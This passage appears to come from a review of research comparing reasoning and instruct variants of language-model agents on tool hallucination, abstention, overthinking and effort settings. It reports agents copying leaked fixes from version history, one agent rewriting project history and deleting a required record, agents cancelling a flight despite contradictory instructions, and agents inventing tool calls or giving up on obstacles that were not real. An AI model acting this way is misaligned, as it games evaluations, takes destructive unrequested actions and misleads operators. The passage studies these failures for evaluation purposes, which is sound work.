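Reinforcement learning might cause the rise even without reasoning. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool-use tasks, with the same reward and settings. One had to think before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The researchers then tried two remedies on the thinking version. The reward in the table measures success on tool-use tasks that the model can solve.

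| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Trained to think first, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Trained to think first, then on preferences | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with a thinking step raised hallucination in the no-tool condition by 55 points, compared with 7 points for training without one. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning is involved. But the thinking version also learned the tasks much better, with its reward rising by 0.23 rather than 0.06. Every training task came with tools that could solve it, so the model never earned a reward for declining. The thinking version may therefore have hallucinated more because it learned more strongly that a tool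 call is always right. Comparing checkpoints of the two versions with equal rewards would help separate this explanation from the effect of thinking.

The damage was specific to tool hallucination. After training with the thinking step, the model scored 2.6 points lower on IFEval but 9.9 points higher on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. An operator who relied on those two benchmarks would have thought the new model was a better agent.

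The first remedy was to tell the model not to use tools it had not been given, which barely helped. The second was direct preference optimization on pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response was to use the tool when it was available and otherwise to admit that it was missing. This reversed about 60% of the rise in no-tool hallucination but lost almost half of the gain in reward. Two remedies tested on one small model are too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility".

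Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by comparing its activations (the values it computes) before and after training. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems, where 1 means identical, but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) presents this drop as the mechanism of tool hallucination. However, when Yin and colleagues trained the model on tool tasks instead, its activations changed by similar amounts on tool requests and mathematics problems. They acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation.

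### How much changes when the weights stay the same

The largest effects come from a 7B model that the researchers trained and from two small distilled models. The distilled models are poor evidence about the effect of thinking because DeepSeek built them from base models, including a mathematics-specialised one for Qwen, while the comparison models are general instruct models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that fine-tuning alone or reinforcement learning alone tends to increase hallucination, while a full pipeline of both can reduce it. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

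Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3 gives a cleaner test, and the effect is uneven. Thinking raised the number of requests on which Qwen3-8B hallucinated from 107 to 168 with a distractor, but only from 12 to 16 with no tool. If we treat the two modes' results as independent samples, the rise with a distractor is about five standard errors, and the other three rises, including both for Qwen3-32B, are each less than two.

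The one clear result on the same weights, Qwen3-8B's 61 extra hallucinations, may be partly due to prompt wording. In the no-tool condition, both variants received the same one-line prompt. In the distractor condition, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think first and then call functions, and it included a worked example.

A few judging errors could also produce a difference of four requests. The judge had to distinguish an agent that claims to use a function from one that only shows how a user might call it, and those responses can look alike. Yin and colleagues checked a subset by hand and report that the "vast majority" of judgments agreed with people, but they give no rate. Some of their sample responses include the thinking text. If the judge read this text for every reasoning model, it may have counted tools that a model considered and then rejected.

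The effect also appears in larger models. The thinking checkpoints of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek and Kimi K2 all hallucinated more than their instruct counterparts, by 2 to 9 points. These gaps are much smaller than those in the 7B and 8B models, and they may come from differences in training data as well as from thinking. For an operator choosing between the released models, the instruct variant is still the safer choice in every pair on this benchmark.

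### Fewer unnecessary calls, more missed ones

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) later found the reverse in one hybrid model, Qwen3-4B. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, they tested it with thinking off and on, using some requests that required a tool and others for which no available tool was suitable. They used three system prompts: a neutral one, a brief warning against unnecessary calls, and an emphatic ban on them.

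| System prompt | Calls when no tool fits | Missed calls when a tool is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29.7% → 0.7% | 17.3% → 19.1% |
| Brief warning | 34.4% → 1.9% | 2.8% → 15.7% |
| Emphatic ban | 26.0% → 0.4% | 13.8% → 20.2% |

Thinking almost eliminated unnecessary calls under every prompt, but it also increased missed calls, most of all with the brief warning.

The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Ke and colleagues counted only calls that the model made after its trace. An agent that made up a restaurant's address without calling anything would pass their test and fail Yin and colleagues' test. Thinking might therefore reduce invented calls but leave invented answers as common as before, or make them more common. Neither study reports invented calls and invented answers separately.

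The measured rates also depend heavily on the choice of requests and prompts. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B made a call in 9.1% of cases with no tool and 1.1% with a distractor in Ke and colleagues' tests, but in 4.1% and 36.2% in Yin and colleagues'. Even the harder condition differs between the two benchmarks, so neither gives a general rate of tool hallucination for either variant.

For an operator, the type of error matters as much as the rate. A scaffold that looks up each function in a table will not find an invented one, so it can return an error without running anything. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many other defences lack this check, because they only choose among real tools or decide whether to permit a real one. A call to an irrelevant but real tool passes the lookup and runs. If the model invents an answer without calling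 a tool, a check on calls can't catch it.

Constrained decoding, which forces models to produce well-formed output, prevents most malformed calls but can make models worse at abstaining. In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), it improved tool choice in all six comparisons with free output, but models abstained less often in five of the six. An operator who adds a format constraint should therefore check that it permits a response with no call, and test how often the model uses that option.

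Reasoning can cause missed tool calls. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model used a tool correctly with thinking off but not with thinking on. In one type of case, the model worked through a calculation in its trace and gave a confident wrong answer without running any code. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up before searching for it. These cases were chosen to illustrate how thinking can hurt, so they don't show how often it does.

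Ke and colleagues also reduced both errors with a system that uses a small part of the network's activations to predict whether the model is about to make an unnecessary call or miss a needed one. The system adjusts the activations only in those cases. Across six models with thinking off, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct use of needed tools rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of most commercial models can't use it.

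With thinking on, such a detector predicts unnecessary calls much better at the end of the reasoning trace than at the end of the prompt. For Qwen3-4B, its average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.68 between those two points, where 1 is perfect. The model seems to decide whether to call a tool while it is thinking, much as the banking agents in the consistency experiment gradually settled on whether to follow a planted instruction.

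### Choosing from thousands of tools

An agent with a large library of tools has to decide which ones to use as well as whether to use any. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, tested this on 765 requests with a library of about 16,000 functions. The model could search the library up to eight times, with five descriptions returned per search, and then had to list the functions it would use. *Precision* is the share of listed functions that were needed, and *recall* is the share of needed functions that the model listed. The F1 score combines them:

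F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Arrows again point from thinking off to thinking on.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 → 0.392 | 0.430 → 0.408 | 0.492 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 → 0.388 | 0.410 → 0.411 | 0.475 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 → 0.268 | 0.466 → 0.280 | 0.490 → 0.275 |

Thinking lowered F1 for all three models. In the two Qwen3 models, the drop came mostly from lower recall, so thinking caused them to omit needed functions more than it caused them to add irrelevant ones. These omissions resemble the missed calls in Ke and colleagues' experiment. Dai and colleagues suggest that when a model hasn't been trained for this task, extra reasoning can broaden its search beyond the request or draw it away from the required functions.

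The results come from one fixed random seed and are reported without margins of error, so the smaller drops of 0.035 and 0.051 are uncertain. The drop for Qwen3.6-27B is too large to dismiss as chance. But responses were limited to 30,000 tokens, and if long traces reached that limit before the model wrote its list, some of the drop would be due to the limit rather than poor choices.

Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search for tools, with and without a written reasoning step before each search. The version with the reasoning step scored lower, at 0.462 compared with 0.513. Its reasoning often just paraphrased the request. The training rewarded finding and selecting the right functions but not useful reasoning, so it did little to encourage good planning.

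All of these requests had suitable functions in the library, so the results reflect how well each variant chooses tools but can't show which is better at declining to call one.

### When the request lacks information

An agent that has the right tool but lacks a fact needed to use it, such as the date of a booking, should ask for it. The closest comparison of matched variants on this point is *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), which used single questions without tools. It tested six pairs of instruct and reasoning variants with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary quantity deleted, and others were unanswerable for different reasons, such as a false premise. Saying "I don't know" and asking for clarification both counted as abstaining.

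The instruct variants did better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs. The reasoning variants showed the opposite pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes abstention worse. But their statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if a reasoning variant only became better at answering. One pair is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a distilled model, which has the weaknesses already described.

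The reasoning variants seem to have more trouble stopping than noticing that information is missing. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace, then kept reasoning. Their traces tended to be longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while human participants spent about the same time on both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used this finding to design a reward that penalises reasoning past the point where the trace establishes whether information is missing. Training three 4B models and one 8B model this way improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%, while the models largely kept their ability to answer. This is further evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, though it comes from question answering rather than from agents with tools.

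There is less evidence on newer and larger models, but it is less discouraging. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on questions about uncertainty. It roughly halved their errors about facts stated in the context, but raised errors about cause and effect from about 20% to 24–25%. With thinking on, an agent may therefore read its tools' output more accurately but be more likely to invent the effects of an action.

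For recent models acting as agents, a missing tool is one of the easier problems. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which a small change to the second task makes it wrong to act. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the first task and declines or asks in the second. The models passed an average of 67% of pairs where the change removed a necessary capability, 51% where it removed a parameter from the request, and 28% where it introduced conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of the missing-capability pairs. SimpleToolHalluBench may therefore exaggerate how much of a problem missing tools are in practice for the strongest models, but missing or contradictory information remains a serious problem.

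*AgentAbstain* reports failures similar to those in Tsvilodub and colleagues' traces, though it doesn't compare thinking on and off. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking were contradictory.

More reasoning also did little to stop a coding agent from making unnecessary changes. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist, at four levels of reasoning effort. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, with a margin of error of about 7 points at each level. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the paper recommends telling agents explicitly that making no change is a valid outcome.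 A similar instruction barely helped the ReCall model, which had been rewarded in training only for solving tasks with tools.

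## Which variant completes more tasks?

At high reasoning effort, most models complete more whole tasks with thinking on than off, but the gain is far smaller than on mathematics questions. At low effort, thinking lowers the success rate about as often as it raises it. Early studies of coding agents reported worse results for reasoning models, which thought too much and acted too little.

### Overthinking in early coding agents

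Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tested 19 models on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be seeking or using feedback from its environment. It takes three forms:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent makes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
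- **Premature disengagement:** the agent ends the task because it predicts an outcome that it has not checked.

A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 3,908 runs from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 meant that the agent interacted appropriately with its environment, and 8 to 10 meant that it had become detached from that environment. The judge had no information about whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

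Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among non-reasoning models. The average overthinking score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for non-reasoning models. The paper's introduction describes the reasoning models' scores as "nearly three times higher", but the averages differ by only about 60%.

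This correlation can't establish that thinking made the agents fail. An agent may plan in circles because the bug is too hard for it, and quitting early is almost a form of failure. The difference between the two groups also mostly disappears when the models are closely related. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31, while the full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3. The small distilled R1 models overthought more than the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes (6.7 versus 5.0), but distillation may have weakened them as agents in other ways.

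OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort. It also overthought less at high effort, with an average overthinking score of 2.43 compared with 2.77 at low effort. Letting o1 use its native tool calls had a larger effect than raising its reasoning effort. With native tool calls at high effort, its success rate rose to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

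### More effort on nine benchmarks

A broader test later in 2025 also showed little benefit from thinking. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They tested three Claude models with thinking off and on, and o4-mini at low and high effort. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

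With higher effort, accuracy rose in 15 cases and fell or stayed the same in the other 21. Declines may therefore have been no more common than improvements, so the paper's abstract is too strong in describing higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". This tally also counts a one-task change the same as a large one.

The Claude models had a thinking budget of only 4,096 tokens, well below the length of Qwen3-8B's answers to hard competition problems. The result is therefore good evidence that a modest amount of thinking did not reliably help the agents of 2025, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a large amount.

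### The same weights with thinking on and off

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison on recent models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same for each model. Seven could also run with thinking off. The agent tasks were the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives success rates with thinking off, at low effort, and at the highest level tested.

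| Model | Terminal-Bench: off | Low | Highest | SWE-Bench Pro: off | Low | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 70.8% | 40.9% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 82.0% | 43.2% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 75.3% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | 71.9% | 50.0% | – | 43.2% |
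| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

At the highest effort, thinking raised the success rate in 10 of the 14 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two. The average gain was about 10 points on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about as much on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, but much less on τ²-bench.

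On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, the same seven models gained an average of 52 points. One reason for the difference may be that an agent without a thinking trace can still work through a problem in steps, by running a command and reading the result. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every thinking level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort.

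Low effort did no better overall than turning thinking off, raising the success rate in six comparisons and lowering it in six. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 18 percentage points fewer tasks at low effort than with thinking off, possibly because the researchers apparently disabled thinking without lowering the effort setting. That setting also governs how much a Claude agent reads and checks, so the agent with thinking off may have worked more thoroughly than the one at low effort. If so, low effort may not be a safe compromise for an operator who wants to save money.

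These figures are uncertain because each agent ran each task only once at each effort level. With 44 tasks, a single task changes the score by 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals on SWE-Bench Pro are nearly 30 points wide. GLM-5.2's loss on that benchmark amounts to three tasks. The rules may also have lowered scores at the highest effort levels, because Terminal-Bench has time limits and SWE-Bench Pro runs that cost more than $5 were counted as failures even if they passed the tests.

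### When extra effort goes into finding the answer

The SWE-Bench Pro scores in the table come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, the project's version history often contained the real fix, which an agent could find and copy. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort.

When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, much of the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared. Across the seven models, turning thinking on at the highest level raised the average score by about 17 points in the original version and 9 in the corrected one. GPT-5.6-sol improved from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest in the original, but scored 59.1% at both levels in the corrected version. Comparing variants on a benchmark with this kind of leak can therefore greatly overstate how much thinking helps with the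 work itself.

Higher effort also led agents to check their work more often. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort but failed it at its highest effort. It did more checking at the highest effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

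### Gains and losses behind the average

An agent whose success rate rises may still fail tasks it solved before. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from its second-highest effort level to its highest, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks it had failed before but no longer solved eight others.

Some of these losses are ordinary variation between runs. Sun and colleagues checked published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level, and found losses at about the rate expected by chance. The losses therefore don't show that thinking makes particular tasks harder, but an operator who raises the effort setting should still expect failures on some tasks that the model completed before.

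The DeepSWE results are more favourable to high effort than the single runs are. The table gives each model's pass@2.

| Model | Low effort | Second-highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% |

Thinking was on in both columns, so the table shows the effect of more thinking, not of turning it on. The gains are still large, and the model that was weakest at low effort gained the most.

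### Why thinking should help on long tasks

Thinking probably matters more as tasks get longer. A late step may depend on several earlier ones, and a reasoning trace lets the model work out those connections before it acts. Small improvements on each part also add up when every part has to be right.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) shows how large the second effect can be. The study analysed 90 runs in which coding agents built the same application, a shared board where teams post and move cards, from one detailed specification. A human evaluator graded each run on 14 criteria, such as whether cards moved between columns and whether data survived a restart. Each criterion earned 3 points if the feature worked first time, 2 if the agent fixed it after one prompt describing the fault, and 1 if it never worked, for a maximum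 score of 42.

The comparison of effort levels uses 36 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, half at "high" and half at the next level up, "xhigh". At each level, six runs used the basic set-up, six had a browser-testing tool, and six had a long prompt asking for an attractive design.

| | High effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 42 | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Runs with every criterion right first time | 5 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
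| Corrective prompts needed | 16 | 3 |

The average score barely moved, but the share of perfect first attempts rose from 28% to 89%. The published scores imply that the agents missed 17 of 252 criteria on the first attempt at high effort and 3 of 252 at xhigh. Those are failure rates of 6.7% and 1.2% per criterion. If the failures were independent, the chance of getting all 14 right would be

(1 − 0.067)^14 ≈ 38% and (1 − 0.012)^14 ≈ 85%

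These are fairly close to the observed rates, so a modest drop in mistakes can greatly reduce how often an operator has to step in.

The study is observational and covers one application and one human evaluator, and Mehta advises treating the effect sizes as approximate. Both settings had thinking on, so the study compares effort levels, not reasoning and instruction-tuned variants. The basic runs also produced about the same amount of output at both levels (roughly 45,000 tokens), so it is unclear what the agents did differently.

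The gain also disappeared in 12 runs that Mehta later added with a one-paragraph design prompt, where only one in six was perfect at each effort level. The prompt led agents to write more elaborate interfaces, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. Including these runs, 6 of 24 first attempts were perfect at high effort and 17 of 24 at xhigh.

The pattern was different on a difficult scientific analysis, where higher effort brought a large gain at first and then no clear gain. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) includes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle-physics analysis, scored relative to an expert's reference analysis. At low effort, none of the three sessions scored above 11%. The average score was 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. Scores at a single level ranged from 8% to 89%, so the differences among the upper three levels could easily be due to chance. A maximum-effort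 session cost about twice as much as one at the default level.

Not every open-ended task benefits from more effort. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 agent runs and found that the effect of effort on quality depended on the measure of quality. Effort had its clearest effect on the resources the agents consumed.

### Recovering from errors

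Agents make mistakes in most long runs, so success depends partly on whether they recover. In two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed tool call. Runs in which the agent fixed a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, since stronger agents are better at both recovering and succeeding, but it suggests that a reasoning variant's ability to correct itself could help it complete more tasks.

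*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at different levels of reasoning effort on 20 episodes of five tasks each. Higher effort raised the share of episodes it completed from 55% to 100% in the basic condition, and from 10% to 90% in a harder condition called "drift". The extra reasoning reduced failed searches, but the results don't show that the agent found the most efficient way to recover.

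Reasoning can't remove every obstacle to completing a task. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of the failed tasks in three benchmarks, the agent had encountered a problem in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

### When the agent has to look

Thinking can combine facts already in the context, but it can't supply a fact the agent has never seen. Suppose an agent needs the name of a database column, and four names are equally plausible. If it guesses, it will be right 25% of the time however long it reasons, whereas one call that lists the columns would show it the correct name.

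Instruct variants also act without checking first. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files and databases, all with thinking off. Two common failures were guessing a database's structure instead of inspecting it and replacing a missing item with a similar one. Overthinking therefore isn't the only cause of this mistake.

The same work suggests that a model with suitable training doesn't need thinking for routine tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest success rate of the three models on the full benchmark, at 92.2%, and the lowest was 58.5%. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's lead to reinforcement learning, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scored lower.

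Thinking and acting can also support each other. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (*Solver to System*, 2026) gave agents scripts that simulate physical processes such as heat flow. Each of the 32 scripts had a faulty copy that still ran but violated the physics, for example through a reversed sign. The agent first judged from the code alone whether a script was physically valid. It could then take up to six actions, such as running the script or testing its output, before revising its judgment.

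Running the code helped most when the agent had judged poorly from reading alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off became 9.3 points more accurate. Gemini 3.7 Flash at high thinking was already 93% accurate from reading and gained only 1.9 points. Running code can therefore make up for some of what an agent misses when thinking is off.

But thinking also seemed to help Gemini 2.5 Flash use what it had learned from running the code. Berman and colleagues counted how often an agent rated a faulty script as more valid than its correct counterpart. Thinking gave no advantage before the agent ran the code, when the error rate was 15% with thinking on and 12% with it off. Afterwards, the rate was 6% with thinking on and 13% with it off.

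The model's generation probably mattered more than the thinking setting. At high thinking, 21% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations of faulty scripts made a false claim about the code, even though it had correctly identified the scripts as faulty. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate was 4.9% at low thinking and 3.2% at high. The study did not test the newer model with thinking off, so it compares the two variants in only one model.

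Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained small models to solve hard problems with a tool that runs code. They distinguish *reactive* agents, which think briefly and call the tool often, from *deliberative* agents, which think for longer and make fewer calls. The strongest models were deliberative, and over 70% of their calls succeeded. The researchers conclude that thinking before a call improves the call, but they did not vary the style separately from the training method, so the better training may have produced both the style and the success.

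The reasoning variant was no better than the instruct variant as a starting point for this training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored well at first but hardly used the tool, and its calls fell to nearly zero as training went on. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of tool use before the reinforcement learning, it began to use the tool but ended up only matching the agent that had started from the instruct variant. They suggest that the reasoning variant had to unlearn its habit of solving everything in its trace. That habit does limited harm on mathematics problems, because the answer doesn't depend on anything outside the model, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that has to read a customer's booking.

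A testing tool helps only if it can detect the faults that occur. In Mehta's study, the browser-testing tool raised the median cost of Opus 4.7's runs by 42% at high effort and 68% at xhigh, without improving reliability. Most first-attempt failures occurred while installing or deploying the application, and a tool that inspects the application's pages can't detect those.

### Short tasks, easy tasks and small budgets

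Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested agents on 171 subtasks from 40 hacking challenges, allowing one attempt and at most five steps per subtask. Turning thinking on changed the scores of the two largest comparison models by no more than one subtask.

This fits the idea that thinking matters most on long tasks, since a five-step run leaves little room for steps to depend on much earlier ones or for the model to recover from mistakes. However, a net change of one subtask could conceal several gains and losses that mostly cancel out. The result also comes from one scaffold with a very tight step limit, so it doesn't show that thinking is useless in security work.

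A task can also be too easy to show any difference. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels, so raising effort above the default could not have improved its score. One task had seemed to leave room for improvement until the researchers traced the two missing points to faults in their own checker.

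A variant that otherwise does better can do worse when the token budget is tight. Mayoral-Vilches also tested alias3-micro, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 84 questions about security incidents. The agent could send up to six queries to a database. It had 256 tokens per request with thinking off and 1,536 with thinking on. In the harder condition, the database lacked the tables of ready-made alerts.

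| Condition | Thinking | Valid final answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tables | Off | 68 | 26 |
| All tables | On | 34 | 30 |
| No alert tables | Off | 70 | 10 |
| No alert tables | On | 8 | 5 |

With thinking on and all tables available, the agent gave a valid answer to only 34 questions, but 30 of those answers were correct. With thinking off, it answered twice as many and got fewer right. This may be partly because the thinking agent finished only the easier questions. When the alert tables were missing, the agent with thinking on rarely finished and got half as many right as it did with thinking off.

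Another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. On 478 questions about malware reports, which needed no actions, the same model got 20 right when its thinking and answer shared one token limit. The model got 123 right when the software requested the final answer separately, and 99 with thinking off and a fixed output format. For a small reasoning variant, setting aside enough tokens for the answer can matter more than turning thinking on.

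## Which variant makes sounder choices under uncertainty and with others?

Tests can show whether an agent fixed a bug, but many of an agent's decisions have no answer key. A lending agent may turn down someone who would have repaid the loan and still have decided well on the facts it had. In such cases an operator can only ask whether the choice was *sound*, which requires three things:

- The agent's beliefs depend on the evidence and not on what is at stake.
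- Its choice follows from those beliefs and the payoffs.
- It makes the same choice if someone merely reorders or rewords the options.

Reasoning variants do better than instruct variants on gambles with stated odds. In games with other players, they often cooperate less. However, most of that evidence compares different models, and the effect is much smaller in the one hybrid model that researchers tested with thinking on and off.

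### Acting against a stated probability

Suppose a college uses an agent to decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. If p is the chance that the student drops out, then

expected cost of offering support = (1 − p) × 100

expected cost of waiting = p × 1,000

Offering support has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. An agent that estimates p at 20% faces an expected cost of 80 if it offers support and 200 if it waits, so waiting would go against its own belief. An agent makes a different error if it states 20% after reading the student's record but 5% after also reading the costs. Waiting would then fit its stated belief, but it changed that belief without any new evidence.

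Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models for both errors. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. Each model first estimated the probability of an event five times from the facts alone. Then, in a fresh context, it received the same facts with a decision to make, and gave a probability and an action. The researchers varied the costs in five ways and the wording in eight, such as presenting the decision as a bet or an insurance purchase.

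When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Prompting them to reason step by step lowered this error rate to 5–8% for Gemma 4 12B and the 4B and 9B Qwen models. The other three models still erred on 15–50% of items with step-by-step prompting or a worked example.

Step-by-step reasoning did less to keep payoffs from influencing the models' beliefs. After allowing for random variation between samples, mentioning payoffs moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points with direct answers and by 10 to 27 points with step-by-step prompting or a worked example.

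This experiment compares two prompting styles on instruct models, not reasoning variants with instruct variants. The researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode to score the visible reasoning. The results suggest that a thinking trace could help a model apply payoffs correctly, but they don't show that it would, and they give little reason to expect a trace to make the model's beliefs steadier.

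Training reduced both errors. After fine-tuning on direct answers, the shift in beliefs fell to 2–12 points. But when the payoffs were presented in a form absent from training, 16–43% of the models' direct decisions still contradicted their stated beliefs. An operator should therefore test an agent on the wording it will be given in use.

### Gambles, option order and framing

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and instruct variants more directly. They gave 20 models choices between two gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 against some alternative. They swapped the order of the gambles and presented them as gains or as losses. They also replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes in some trials. They measured sensitivity to order as

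order consistency = 1 − average difference in how often the model picks a gamble when its position changes

A model that picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second scores 0.4 on that pair. Order and gain-or-loss framing barely affected the leading reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational models. The reasoning models' choices also correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models.

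Most of these models come from different families or generations, but in two pairs, the models are separate checkpoints of the same family and size. Ge and colleagues estimated a *decisiveness* parameter for each model. A value near 0 means the model chooses almost at random, and the maximum allowed value, 1,000, means it nearly always picks the gamble it values more.

| Model | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Past outcomes: gains | Past outcomes: losses |
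|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

The thinking checkpoint was more decisive than its instruct counterpart in all eight comparisons. Qwen3-30B Instruct chose close to randomly when gambles had stated odds and involved losses. The direction of the difference is clear, but the exact parameter values mean little because the researchers warn that their fitting method can push parameters to their limits.

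The gap may come from training as well as from thinking. Ge and colleagues suggest that the two Olmo variants diverge mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which fits Nyandwi and colleagues' results. Visible reasoning alone did not eliminate the gap. Most conversational models came closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to give a one-sentence reason, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement.

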